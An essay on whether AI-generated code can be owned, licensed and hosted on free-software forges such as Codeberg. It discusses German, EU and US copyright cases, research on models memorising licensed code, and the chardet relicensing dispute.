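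A host's ban also overrides the choices of the people who run a project. A maintainer who has read and tested every generated line may still have to move the project to another host. Both forges have softened their bans. SourceHut allows mirrors, and the informal guidelines in Codeberg's *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* suggest that maintainers who accept generated contributions from others are unlikely to be affected if they don't otherwise use LLMs heavily.

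Developers of the programming language Haskell debated the same underlying issue in the month of Codeberg's vote. On the Haskell mailing list (2026), Moritz Angermann argued that a policy should set the minimum that people who disagree need in order to work together, and he contrasted this with policies that also express a community's values. The person he was replying to largely agreed about the minimum, but wanted the project to state a preference for handwritten code without requiring it. Codeberg has reason to want both kinds of policy, because it is an association of people with a shared mission and also infrastructure for many users who never agreed to every part of that mission.

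### The questions that divide them

Some of this disagreement is about values, and evidence about code will not settle it. Anyone who finds AI's energy use intolerable has a reason to refuse AI-written software even if it is flawless. The other disputes depend more on law and fact.

Copyright ownership matters most to the kernel's approach. A contributor can certify that they have the right to submit code, but their signature doesn't create copyright where the law recognises none. If modest human input is enough for copyright protection, a project may need only a person who takes responsibility for the code. If it isn't, a maintainer could do everything properly and still be unable to enforce the GPL on that code.

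Someone who submits AI-written code can promise that it infringes nobody's rights, but has no practical way to know. How much that matters depends on how often models reproduce other people's work and whether anyone can find the copies. If models copy often and the copies are hard to find, that would support Gentoo's position and make Codeberg's ban on "mostly" AI-generated code look too lenient.

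Code security depends partly on review. If it depends mostly on review, a host should ask whether anyone checks the code rather than who wrote it.

The harm to the free-software commons may come from generated projects hosted on a forge, or from generated pull requests sent to other people's projects. Godot's reviewers are suffering from the pull requests, so refusing to host generated projects would not help them much.

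A ban on AI-written code is also hard to apply. LWN reported in 2025 that the kernel developer Kees Cook opposed any ban as "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable". SourceHut accepts that it will miss people who lie, and Codeberg must also judge how much of a project's code is AI-generated. The kernel's rule on responsibility avoids much of this problem, because submitters are answerable for their patches even if they hide their use of an LLM. Limits on storage or machine time also work without anyone disclosing AI use.

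## Whether AI-generated code can be owned and licensed

Only the owner of code can release it under a free licence. If a model wrote most of a program, the person who publishes it may own only a small part, and may have no right to set some of the conditions in the licence file. This problem would exist even if the model had copied nothing.

### Why a free licence needs an owner

Copyright covers code by default, so sharing software is illegal unless the owner allows it, as the Free Software Foundation Europe's legal guide *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) points out. A free licence gives everyone that permission in advance, on conditions such as MIT's requirement to keep the copyright notice or the GPL's copyleft.

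Licence conditions are enforceable because breaking them ends the permission to copy the code. A company that puts GPL code into a closed product has no permission for the copies it sells, so the copyright owner can sue for infringement. If nobody owns the code, the company doesn't need permission and has no reason to accept the conditions. According to FOSS Force (2026), every open-source licence, going back to the original GPL, depends on copyright in this way.

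A contract can bind people regardless of who owns the code, but generally only if they agreed to it. Most people who copy free software from a public repository haven't signed one.

An AI service's terms can keep the provider from claiming the code, but they can't give the customer a copyright that the law doesn't recognise. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *Generative tooling terms reviewed*, Anthropic claims no ownership of what Claude produces through Amazon's Bedrock service, and Amazon treats the output of its own coding assistant as the customer's content. In *Common legal questions around LLMs?*, a discussion about policy for the Haskell compiler GHC, a participant asked whether users who later break a provider's terms could retroactively lose their rights to code that a project might already contain.

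### The test in German and EU law

German law on software copyright follows the European Union's *Directive 2009/24/EC* (2009), which protects a program if it is "the author's own intellectual creation". Member states may apply no other test, such as whether the program is good or elegant. The author must be a natural person or a group of them, which rules out an AI model. A country may also designate a legal person, such as a company, as the rightholder, but an AI model isn't a legal person either.

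Germany's Copyright Act applies the same test twice. In the English text on the government's Gesetze im Internet website, § 2 lists computer programs among literary works and counts only "the author's own intellectual creations" as works. § 69a covers software specifically, and the bill that proposed it protected programs that are individual works resulting from their author's own intellectual creation.

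The directive protects the expression of a program but not the ideas behind it. This is a problem for anyone who claims authorship of the code because they wrote the prompt. A prompt such as "Sort my photos by date and skip the duplicates" describes what a program should do, which is an idea, and the model writes the code that expresses it.

A developer who writes a detailed design first might have a better claim. The directive counts preparatory design material as part of a program if a program can later result from it. Someone who specified the data structures and wrote out the logic step by step could argue that the generated code merely translates a design they own. That argument seems plausible but is untested.

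### The Munich logos

The Munich District Court (Amtsgericht), the city's local court, applied the general test to AI output on 13 February 2026 in *On the copyright protection of products created using generative artificial intelligence* (2026) (case 142 C 9786/25). A man had generated three logos and put them on his website, and an acquaintance copied them onto another site. The two had argued before about whether copyright covers AI output, so the court first considered whether the lawsuit was partly motivated by academic interest. It accepted that the dispute was real, then ruled against the man on all three logos.

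He had put very different amounts of work into them:

- For a laptop with a floating law book, he gave a two-line description asking for something "simple but unusual".
- For an envelope in front of a building with columns, he wrote and tested a prompt of about 1,700 characters. Much of it was general, such as a request for a modern, minimal style. It offered the model a choice of motifs and let it add colours it thought suitable.
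- For a handshake with a bell, he picked one of four suggestions and then revised it over several rounds. He changed the skin colours, asked for more delicate hands and a more artistic bell, and corrected mistakes in the fingers.

The court did not rule out copyright in AI output. A person's creative influence could be enough, even if it came gradually over a series of prompts, but the creative elements in the prompts had to "dominate the output" so much that the whole was that person's own creation. The long prompt did not qualify because copyright protects creative choices rather than effort, and the court saw no difference between this prompt and a written order to a human designer. Choosing among four suggestions and correcting errors were not enough either.

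Wolters Kluwer's *The 'Prompter' as Copyright Author?* described this as the first German decision on whether a prompter is the author of the output, and contrasted the logos with Gerhard Richter's window in Cologne Cathedral. Richter used a computer program to arrange 11,263 squares of glass, partly at random. But he chose the 72 colours and the rules for mirroring the patterns, and changed the result by hand where it happened to look like numbers or faces. When a dispute over the window reached Cologne's higher regional court in 2025, nobody contested that copyright covered it. A person who controls the framework and the final form can therefore leave a lot to a machine and still be the author.

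### How far the ruling carries over to code

The Munich ruling is a weak precedent because it comes from the lowest level of the civil courts, does not bind other judges, and concerned applied art rather than software. Its reasoning is harder to dismiss, because the court relied on the EU's general concept of a work, and the software directive uses nearly the same words. The law firm Taylor Wessing also said the ruling agrees with most decisions so far, including a 2023 Prague decision that denied copyright in an image generated from a general prompt.

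Vibe coding would very probably fail the Munich test. Telling a model to fix a broken login page is much like telling it that the fingers have the wrong colour. A long list of features resembles the 1,700-character prompt, because it sets requirements and leaves the model to decide how to meet them. A developer who designs the modules, tells the model how they should fit together, and rewrites whatever doesn't suit the design is closer to Richter.

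Under EU case law, choices dictated by technical considerations don't count as creative, which is a difficulty for code but mostly not for logos. Many of the instructions a careful programmer gives a model are technical, such as which index to add to a database or how to stop two processes from overwriting each other's data. These instructions may take great skill and still do little to establish authorship. The same rule applies to handwritten code, but its author also makes hundreds of small choices about structure, order and naming. A programmer who generates code leaves most of those choices to the model.

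### Who has to prove it

A developer who sues over copied code may have to prove that a person wrote it. On 17 December 2025 the Frankfurt Regional Court ruled on song lyrics that the defendant said were AI-generated (case 2-06 O 401/25). According to Hogan Lovells' *Copyrightability of AI-Generated song lyrics*, German law initially presumes that the named author wrote the work. Because the defendant countered with an expert opinion that pointed to AI use, the songwriter had to explain why the expert was wrong and how she had written the lyrics. If she had used AI, she would also have had to say which elements were her own.

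She won with the help of an affidavit, which was enough because these were preliminary proceedings. The court thought the odd breaks in her lyrics suggested AI use but could equally reflect artistic freedom. It added, without having to decide the point, that the case against copyright would have been strong if she had used AI to create the lyrics.

Many developers let their tools record AI use in the commit history, which anyone can read on a public forge. A company accused of breaking the GPL could cite those records to challenge the developer's authorship, and might not need an expert to do so.

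FSFE advises developers to document what they wrote, arranged or changed, and supports disclosing AI use in a contribution. The advice is sensible, but following it also gives anyone disputing the developer's copyright a list of the parts that may have no owner. FSFE acknowledges that licensing complications may tempt people to hide their use of AI. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reported that businesses were documenting their engineers' work and relying more on trade secrets, but code on a public forge is no longer secret.

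### The United States

US authorities have reached much the same position. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concluded that existing law can deal with AI output case by case. People don't lose copyright by using AI to assist their creativity, and their own expression stays protected when it appears alongside AI-generated material. Purely AI-generated material is not protected. The report also concluded that prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the output to count as its author, at least with the technology generally available in January 2025.

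According to FSFE, the Office reasons that the same prompt can produce different results, which suggests that the user doesn't decide how the idea is expressed. Revising a prompt, however long it takes, is like rolling the dice again. American courts reached a similar conclusion well before AI, when they treated a sculptor as the author of a statue despite a non-profit's detailed instructions for it.

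The Office's conclusion could change as the tools change, but better coding agents don't obviously strengthen a developer's claim to copyright. A model that follows a detailed design more closely gives its user more control, but an agent that plans and completes a whole program from a short request leaves the user with fewer choices to claim as their own.

*Thaler v. Perlmutter* is the best-known American case. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture and named his AI system as its author. In 2025, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the Copyright Office's refusal. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, without comment (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) explains that this leaves the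 appeals court's ruling in place but doesn't mean that the Supreme Court agrees with it.

Kühn (2026), in *SCOTUS Declines to Hear LLM-Backed AI Case Regarding Copyright*, a post for the Software Freedom Conservancy, told free-software developers not to panic about the ruling, which is narrower than many people think. Thaler had given up any claim that his prompts made him the author, and he accepted that nobody had changed the picture afterwards. The court therefore decided only that a machine can't be the sole author, and it said that people can hold copyright in work they make with AI.

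Kühn also argued that free-software developers usually ask a model for changes to a large existing codebase and then creatively rework the output before submitting it. This is a good defence of AI-assisted patches to a project like the Linux kernel, but it is much weaker for a program that a model wrote from scratch and nobody revised, which is the sort of project Codeberg had in mind.

*Allen v. Perlmutter* raises the question Thaler gave up, whether a person who uses AI to make a work can be its author. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to refine an image in the image generator Midjourney, and it won first place at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, he compares the generator to a camera and relies on the Supreme Court's 1884 decision that a photographer can be an author. A weakness of the comparison is that the court stressed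 the photographer's own arrangement of the scene and treated the rest of the process as mechanical, while Midjourney determines much of what appears in the picture.

The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* reported that Allen had not disclosed his use of AI in his application, and that the Office wants applicants to limit their claims to their own contributions. In *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 16 January, the Office asked the Colorado court to rule in its favour. The case was still pending on 28 May, when Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) was published, and there is no sign of a ruling since.

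A newer lawsuit may matter to programmers who use a model to rework their own code. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) describes how Sahni used AI software to redraw his sunset photograph in the style of Van Gogh. The Copyright Office refused to register the result, and he sued in California on 8 May 2026.

All these cases are about pictures or song lyrics. No court in Germany or the United States appears to have ruled in 2026 on who owns AI-generated source code. Kühn warned against applying decisions about images directly to software. But Bloomberg Law's *AI Makes Securing Copyright Protection for Software Code Tricky* (2026) stated without reservation that US copyright doesn't cover code without human authorship.

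Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, doubts that the copyright status of AI-generated code is settled, and notes that the cases people usually cite are American. He also points out that Google has reported that AI generates 75% of its new code, and that an OpenAI executive put his company's share at roughly 80%. If nobody owns that code, a large part of a very profitable industry is in the public domain. Guadamuz suggests that the law may have to adapt, or may already have the tools it needs. The industry's size makes courts or legislators more likely to look for a way to protect its code, though it doesn't show that the code has authors.

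### A 10,000-line example

Suppose a developer publishes a 10,000-line program under the GPL. The developer wrote 2,000 lines by hand, making enough creative choices for copyright to protect them, and a model generated the other 8,000 from prompts alone, without copying anyone else's code. A company wants to use the program in a closed-source product without following the licence.

If the company copies all 10,000 lines, it infringes the copyright in the 2,000 handwritten ones. The EU directive gives the owner control over copying a program "in part or in whole". The Frankfurt songwriter could stop the use of an entire song although she had rights only in the lyrics. A developer might likewise be able to stop the distribution of the whole program.

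The company can probably take just the 8,000 generated lines, though, and sell them in a closed product without publishing any source code. Those lines are less useful if the other 2,000 contain the core of the program, because the company then has to replace it. It can write its own code with the same functions, because copyright does not protect ideas, and a model can now do much of that work. But it cannot just have a model reword the handwritten lines. The Frankfurt court held that an AI-edited version of protected lyrics is still covered by the lyrics' copyright if the protected parts are recognisable.

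Real repositories rarely separate human and AI code this clearly. As Ronacher found with his own projects, even the developer may not know who wrote what. The company then risks copying a protected passage by mistake, and FSFE warns that ignorance is generally no defence against infringement. The developer, in turn, may be unable to prove which passages are protected. A cautious company would follow the GPL, though one willing to take more risk might ignore it and bet that the developer has kept no records.

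Ownership matters much less under the MIT license. The company may use all 10,000 lines in a closed product if it keeps the copyright notice. If the 8,000 generated lines have no copyright, the company may leave the notice off them, so the developer loses some credit.

The developer's position improves with more human work. Suppose the developer creatively rewrites 3,000 of the generated lines, changing how they work together as well as the names. The company may then take only the other 5,000 from the finished program. But Git keeps old versions, so if the developer saved the raw output to the repository before revising it, the company can take all 8,000 lines from that version.

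The developer might instead keep the generated lines unchanged but decide how to divide the program into parts and fit them together. The FSFE compares this to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic with images from Midjourney. The US Copyright Office refused to protect the individual images but accepted the author's text and her arrangement of text and images. On that analogy, the company may take single functions but not the whole program with its structure.

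German law also protects creatively arranged collections of works, data "or other independent elements" (translated from GEMA's *Urheberrechtsgesetz*). Functions that often call one another are hardly independent, so a German developer would do better to argue that the program's structure is part of its expression under § 69a. Both arguments fail if the structure came from the model.

| How the 8,000 lines came about | What the company may probably take | Loss under the GPL | Loss under MIT |
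|---|---|---|---|
| A model wrote them from prompts | All 8,000 | Copyleft on those lines | Credit for them |
| The developer then rewrote 3,000 creatively | 5,000, or the raw 8,000 if Git still has them | Copyleft on what it takes | Credit for what it takes |
| The developer arranged them creatively | Single functions | Copyleft on those functions | Credit for them |
| A model edited lines the developer had written | Nothing in which the original is recognisable | Little | Little |

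By line count, the first and third projects are mostly generated, the second is exactly half generated, and the fourth could be counted as mostly generated or not. Yet the developer holds rights in only a fifth of the code in one project and in nearly all of it in another. Copyright depends on who made the creative choices, and the percentage of generated lines is only a rough guide to that.

### What harm unowned code does

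Codeberg's objection is incomplete even if nobody owns most generated code, because a lack of copyright alone doesn't put code outside Codeberg's mission. Codeberg accepts public-domain declarations such as the Unlicense and CC0, and code that never had an owner offers much the same freedom.

A developer posting as soller objected that public-domain code isn't open source as the Open Source Initiative defines it, and that accepting generated code could make software licences unenforceable in the US. Codeberg has settled the first point for its own site by accepting public-domain declarations. The second is overstated. The Copyright Office protects the human-written parts of a mixed work, so adding a generated function to a GPL project doesn't release the handwritten code from the licence.

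Unowned code can still do some harm, starting with false licence notices. A GPL notice on a generated program sets out conditions that may not bind its readers. Honest readers lose out because they follow the notice. The maintainer of an MIT project, for instance, may refuse to reuse a function that is actually free to take. The harm is modest, and most developers who add a false notice probably believe it.

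Unenforceable copyleft is a more serious problem for people who care about the GPL. Someone who improves a GPL project expects others to share their improvements too. If nobody owns most of the code, a company can take that part and share nothing. Copyright still protects the contributor's handwritten patch, but the company may have little use for it. Codeberg recommends copyleft wherever possible, so it has good reason to dislike this outcome. But it can hardly exclude projects for this reason, because it accepts MIT-licensed projects, whose authors deliberately give up copyleft.

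Differences between countries make the position harder to explain to users. FSFE notes that in the UK the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. Ireland has a similar rule, although it is in the EU. British courts haven't yet applied the UK rule to LLM output, but on its wording a vibe coder in London might own a program that would have no owner in Berlin. Ukraine gives a special right in computer-generated output to the AI program's developers or its lawful users. Chinese courts have ruled both ways on whether prompting can give the user copyright in the output, according to Taylor Wessing. Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* that the Indian Copyright Office has accepted copyright in AI-generated work but refused to name an AI system as its author. Someone who takes code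 because it has no copyright at home may therefore infringe copyright when they distribute it abroad.

Codeberg could have dealt with most of this without a ban by requiring developers to put the generated parts of their projects under CC0 or a similar declaration. Such a declaration gives up any rights the developer has or lets everyone use the code, and if the developer has no rights, it is harmless and involves no false claim of ownership. The developer could keep the GPL for the handwritten parts. Marking those parts would be tedious and sometimes impossible, but a developer who wasn't sure could put the whole project under CC0.

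Such a declaration covers only the developer's own rights. If the model has reproduced a stranger's GPL code, the developer can't give that away.

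## Whether AI-generated code copies other people's code

LLMs can separate copyleft code from its licence conditions in more than one way. An AI company may copy a program to train a model. The model may later reproduce part of the program for a user who has never heard of it. Somebody who knows the program well may also have a model rewrite it, then publish the new version under a looser licence. Codeberg uses the phrase "license laundering" for reproduction, but critics of AI rewrites use it for rewriting.

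Copyright law treats training a model and publishing its output as separate acts. A developer needs permission to publish a copied function even if the model was trained lawfully. Unlawful training may make the AI company liable, but a generated program doesn't infringe copyright if it resembles nobody else's code.

### Training on public code

Training begins with downloading code, which copies it. Section 44b of Germany's Copyright Act allows much of this copying as text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital works to find patterns, trends and correlations. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose, even commercially, but must delete the copy once it is no longer needed for the analysis. Rightholders can opt out, but for works published online the opt-out must be machine-readable. The EU directive behind this rule extends the permission to computer programs.

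Free licences are poorly suited to exercising the opt-out. The GPL sets conditions for distributing a program and its modified versions, but it doesn't mention data mining. A crawler can easily read the licence file, but it is doubtful that the file reserves the right to mine the code. Codeberg would also struggle to argue that AI companies lack lawful access to its public repositories, since it invites everybody to clone them. It complains that crawlers load every page of the site instead of cloning the repositories.

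Hamburg's higher regional court applied § 44b on 10 December 2025 in *Kneschke v. LAION*. LAION, a non-profit, had published a dataset of almost six billion links to images, with a description of each. It downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website to check that the description matched, although the site's terms prohibited automated downloads. The court ruled for LAION, holding that both § 44b and a separate exception for scientific research covered the download. It found that the agency's ban, written in ordinary English, was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021. The court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

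The ruling helps AI companies less than it may seem to. LAION built a dataset but did not train a model on it. The research exception would not help with source code, because the directive extends only the general exception to software. Software can now process terms written in ordinary English, so a court might accept a similar ban posted today.

The United States has no such exception, so AI companies rely on fair use, which permits some copying without permission, depending mainly on the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original. On 29 September 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit rejected this defence in a case about a legal search engine. ROSS Intelligence's contractors had written about 25,000 training memos using thousands of headnotes (short summaries of points of law) from Thomson Reuters's database Westlaw. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026),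 in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held that copyright protects the headnotes and that ROSS's use was not fair use, because the company wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the material for a very similar purpose.

An AI developer in the Third Circuit therefore can't defend copying merely by saying it was done to train a machine. The ruling doesn't settle how the law treats AI that generates new text, because ROSS's system only returned passages from existing court opinions, and the judge noted that it was not generative. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in pending AI cases to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately.

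Groups with a stake in those cases already disagree about the ruling. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for a rightholders' group, Madigan (2026) took it as a warning to the makers of generative models. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), called it a disservice to fair use. In June 2025, two federal judges in California had sided with AI companies in cases about training on books, though one thought such copying would often be illegal.

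The reasoning in ROSS does not fit code models neatly. A model that can write almost any program has a broader purpose than one library in its training data, and a free library's developers lose no licence fees. They may still lose users, because people who can generate a date parser on request have less need to install a library for it.

### What models store

A model memorises parts of its training data when it stores them in a way that lets it reproduce them closely or word for word. The Munich Regional Court ruled on memorisation in *GEMA v. OpenAI* on 11 November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics largely unchanged in response to simple requests. The court concluded that the models' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, contained the lyrics, and that storing them there was copying.

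The Munich court held that § 44b did not protect OpenAI, because the section covers copies made to analyse a work, and a model that can still produce the work contains more than an analysis. This is compatible with the Hamburg ruling, which concerned a download made for checking. The Munich court also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, because the users had typed only simple prompts. OpenAI disagreed with the judgment, which was not final when issued.

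Little in this reasoning is specific to songs, so a German court could apply it to a model that reproduces a GPL function. The function would have to be creative enough for copyright, but many short routines aren't. A popular song appears on thousands of web pages in nearly the same words, which makes it easier to memorise than most source code. For Codeberg, the ruling on ChatGPT's answers matters more than the ruling on its parameters, because a forge is more likely to host code made with a model's output than the model itself. OpenAI's responsibility for an answer doesn't excuse a user who publishes it.

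The best-known American case about code has not addressed the main question. Anonymous programmers who had published free software on GitHub sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022 over the coding tools Copilot and Codex. Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* records that the district court dismissed most of a long list of claims in May 2023. By 2026 only three claims remained, two for breach of contract and one under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing copyright information, such as an author's name, from a work.

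In their complaint, the programmers gave examples of Copilot reproducing their code almost verbatim without the notices that their licences require. On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the DMCA claim. Judge Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, reasoned that Copilot removes nothing because it creates a new work that never contained the notice. The programmers also argued that the companies had stripped the notices before training, but the court refused to consider this because they had not properly raised it earlier. According to Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*, the court remarked that their complaint "is not about training. It just isn't."

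The contract claims are still before the district court. The new head of the Open Source Initiative told Vaughan-Nichols that the court had not decided whether the companies honoured the programmers' licences. Karen Sandler, who runs the Software Freedom Conservancy, warned against reading too much into the ruling, in which the court notes that generating code may itself be infringement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had supported the defendants on this point. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026), the group's account of the ruling, calls it a win for programmers because it stops a narrow law from being broadened.

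None of the three claims was for ordinary copyright infringement, so even a complete victory on the contract claims would not establish when generated code infringes copyright. An author who finds a copied function can still sue whoever published it, but has to show that the function is protected by copyright and that the copy is similar enough to infringe.

### How often models reproduce code

Copilot made the problem widely known in 2021, when programmers got it to reproduce a routine from the game *Quake III*, including the original comments. The game's source code is under the GPL, so anyone who accepted the suggestion could have broken the licence without knowing it. GitHub estimated that year that about 0.1% of suggestions contained code copied verbatim from the training data. In 2022 it estimated that about 1% contained matches longer than roughly 150 characters. Both figures are out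 of date because the models and the way people use them have changed.

Xu, Gao and colleagues obtained a more careful estimate in *LiCoEval* (2025). They asked 14 models to complete functions from open-source projects, and counted a result as a match only if it was too similar to existing code to have plausibly been created independently. Even the best-performing models produced such matches in 0.88% to 2.01% of cases. Most models also failed to name the right licence for the code, especially when it was copyleft.

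A generated project may contain hundreds of functions. If these percentages carried over to a project with 500 of them, between 4 and 10 would closely match somebody else's code. That estimate is probably too high for a typical project, because the test used functions that already existed, and a model is less likely to reproduce existing code when a developer asks for something unusual. Many matches would also be with MIT-licensed code, where adding the missing notice solves the problem.

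*On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) found that GPT-4 was more likely to reproduce copyleft code when more of the original code surrounded the missing part. GPT-4 generated more than 70,000 missing methods, which are functions inside a class in Java. JPlag, a plagiarism detector that compares the structure of programs, measured how similar each one was to the original copyleft code. In one set-up, the rest of the class already matched a copyleft project and only the requested method was missing. In another, only the simple methods that read and write the class's data matched.

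That result is reassuring for a developer who starts without any code, but less so for one who pastes in half of a GPL-licensed file and asks the model for the other half. The second developer does have reason to suspect that the model's answer comes from the original file.

Counting only exact copies may miss much of what models memorise. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) counted both exact and "fuzzy", or approximate, matches and found that most were fuzzy. Its benchmark snippets were 57.2% program code and 0.7% licence texts, with the rest made up of documentation and data structures. The models memorised all of these types, including some unique pieces of code, so the matches were not just boilerplate repeated across thousands of projects.

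A fuzzy match can still infringe, since renaming the variables in a copied function doesn't make it a new work. Code that matches only in behaviour may not infringe. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) tested four open models for this kind of match in five programming languages. Coding agents generated varied inputs, ran a model's code and the corresponding training code on them, and compared the results. By this measure, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3 memorised 20% to 70% more than the 7-billion-parameter version.

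Copyright doesn't protect what a program does, so two programs that behave identically may have nothing protected in common. A high rate of functional memorisation therefore shows that a model has learned from a program, but not that its output infringes. Text comparison, by contrast, can miss an infringing copy that somebody has lightly disguised.

So premise 4 of the licensing argument, that generated code may reproduce other people's work, is true. How often this happens is much less certain, especially for the coding agents in use at the time of Codeberg's vote, because these experiments tested older or smaller models. There is also no comparison with human programmers, who paste code from forums and other projects. The Common Pile paper, which describes a dataset of openly licensed text, reports that works under incorrect licences are widespread on the internet, and it also calls this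 "license laundering".

### The chardet rewrite

In March 2026 a dispute about chardet, a small Python library that guesses a text's character encoding, became the leading example of deliberate rewriting. Mark Pilgrim wrote chardet and released version 1.0 in 2006, and Dan Blanchard had taken over as main maintainer by 2013. Its licence was the LGPL, a milder copyleft licence that lets proprietary programs use a library but requires modified versions of the library to stay under the LGPL. Blanchard switched to the permissive MIT licence with version 7.0.0 (Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*).

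Blanchard could not have relicensed the old code without the agreement of the other copyright holders. Debian, a Linux distribution, listed these as Netscape, the Mozilla Foundation, Pilgrim and one more contributor. Blanchard wanted the change because he had hoped since 2014 to get chardet into Python's standard library, the collection of modules that comes with the language, and the LGPL was an obstacle.

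He therefore had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write a replacement, which he released on 2 March as a "ground-up" rewrite. The new version kept the package name and the public interface, meaning the functions that other programs call, and was much faster than the old one. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* reported that he published the design documents and implementation plans with the code.

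Pilgrim objected two days later and asked the maintainers to restore the old licence. According to daily.dev's summary, *No right to relicense this project*, he argued that the LGPL requires modified versions to stay under the LGPL, and that calling the new version a complete rewrite made no difference because the maintainers had full exposure to the original code.

Blanchard conceded that he had known the code for more than ten years and that the new version had not been written in isolation from people who knew the old one. But he argued that such separation is only a means of avoiding copying, and that he could show directly that he had avoided it. He had started from an empty repository and told Claude not to base its work on LGPL or GPL code. He also had figures from JPlag. Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, reported less than 1.3% structural similarity with any earlier release, and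 ShiftMag gave an average of 0.04%. Both can be right, because Meeker's figure is an upper limit.

I think Blanchard has the stronger legal argument. Seeing a program doesn't make everything one writes afterwards a modified version of it. Exposure makes copying easier to prove, but the new code must still contain protected expression from the original. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the third version of the LGPL, made a similar point in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced on 27 March. As far as Fontana knew, nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified protected expression carried over into version 7.0.0 or offered another workable theory of how it broke the licence.

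JPlag's result is strong but not conclusive evidence, because copyright can also protect a program's structure at a higher level than a plagiarism detector compares. No court appears to have examined the code, and there seems to have been no settlement.

ShiftMag thought that keeping the name was a separate mistake and that Blanchard should have published the rewrite as a new project. Anyone who updated chardet in the usual way received a different program under a different licence. A new name would have avoided much of the anger and left Pilgrim's project in place for those who wanted it, but it would not have affected whether the new code copied the old.

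### Clean rooms and training data

Blanchard and Pilgrim were arguing about a method called clean-room rewriting. One team studies an existing program and describes what it does, without passing on any of the code. A second team, which has never seen the original, writes a new program from that description. Because copyright doesn't cover what a program does, the new program is lawful even if it behaves identically. Separating the teams provides evidence against copying, because if the second team never saw the code, any similarities must come from the description or from chance.

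An LLM weakens that evidence because nobody can easily show that a given piece of code was absent from its training data. Claude was very probably trained on chardet, which has been public for twenty years. Starting in an empty repository kept the old files out of the model's context while it worked, but could not remove whatever it had learned from them in training. The instruction to avoid LGPL code has the same limit, since a model can't reliably trace its output to the programs it was trained on.

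*Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025) proposed using two models to restore the wall between reading existing code and writing new code. A powerful model with unknown training data writes detailed instructions, and a weaker model trained only on suitably licensed material writes the code. With these instructions, one weaker model scored more than 66% higher on a code-editing benchmark than it did alone. The approach depends on suitably licensed training data, which is scarce, and even a carefully chosen collection can include copies of code released under the wrong license.

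A model may also rebuild a program without reproducing memorized code. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test that resembles clean-room development. Engineers working with an LLM described the behaviour of 186 public GitHub projects. Coding agents then had four hours to rebuild each project from its description, starting with an empty folder and no internet connection. The best of the 13 models, Claude Opus 5, passed every hidden test for 67.7% of the projects.

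The agents usually wrote much less code than the original projects contained, so they can't have reproduced them in full. They may well have reproduced parts, because the originals were public and probably in their training data. But the benchmark makes it plausible that an AI rewrite can be a new work under copyright law, as the JPlag figures suggest for chardet.

Fast rewriting by AI agents is a bigger problem for copyleft than memorisation is. Copyleft has always allowed people to write their own program with the same functions as an existing one. It worked because sharing improvements to a good program was usually less work than writing a replacement. If an agent can write the replacement in an afternoon, a company can avoid the GPL without copying anything.

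Shortly before the chardet release, the developer dskoll (2026) complained in a comment on *Is it free software?* of "copyleft washing", in which somebody passes copyleft code through an LLM and treats the result as free of its conditions, even when it is very similar to the original. If the result is that similar, the conditions probably still apply, and only the notice has been removed. If it isn't, the conditions never applied to it, and "laundering" is a moral complaint about taking advantage of other people's work, which copyright has always allowed as long as nobody copies their expression.

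The AI clause doesn't distinguish between these cases. It would exclude a rewrite like chardet 7.0.0 from Codeberg, assuming Claude wrote most of it, even though its maintainer had checked it for copying more thoroughly than most people check handwritten code.

### Provider promises and similarity filters

AI companies' terms typically assign the output to the user, but the companies can't transfer rights to a function that someone else owns.

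Indemnities are more useful. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to defend certain paying customers against copyright claims over output and to cover the resulting damages. The promises have conditions. Microsoft, for instance, required customers to keep its filters on. The indemnities generally cover business products, which leaves out a volunteer on a free or personal account. Someone who downloads a customer's project from Codeberg isn't covered either, because they have no contract with the AI company.

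The Apache Software Foundation expects contributors to check both an AI tool's terms and its output. The terms must not restrict the output in a way that conflicts with open source. Contributors also have to make sure that any third-party material in the output is used with permission and under a compatible licence. Output that copyright would not protect even if a human had written it is also acceptable. A tool that reports similarities to its training data, or a separate code scan, can give a contributor reasonable certainty.

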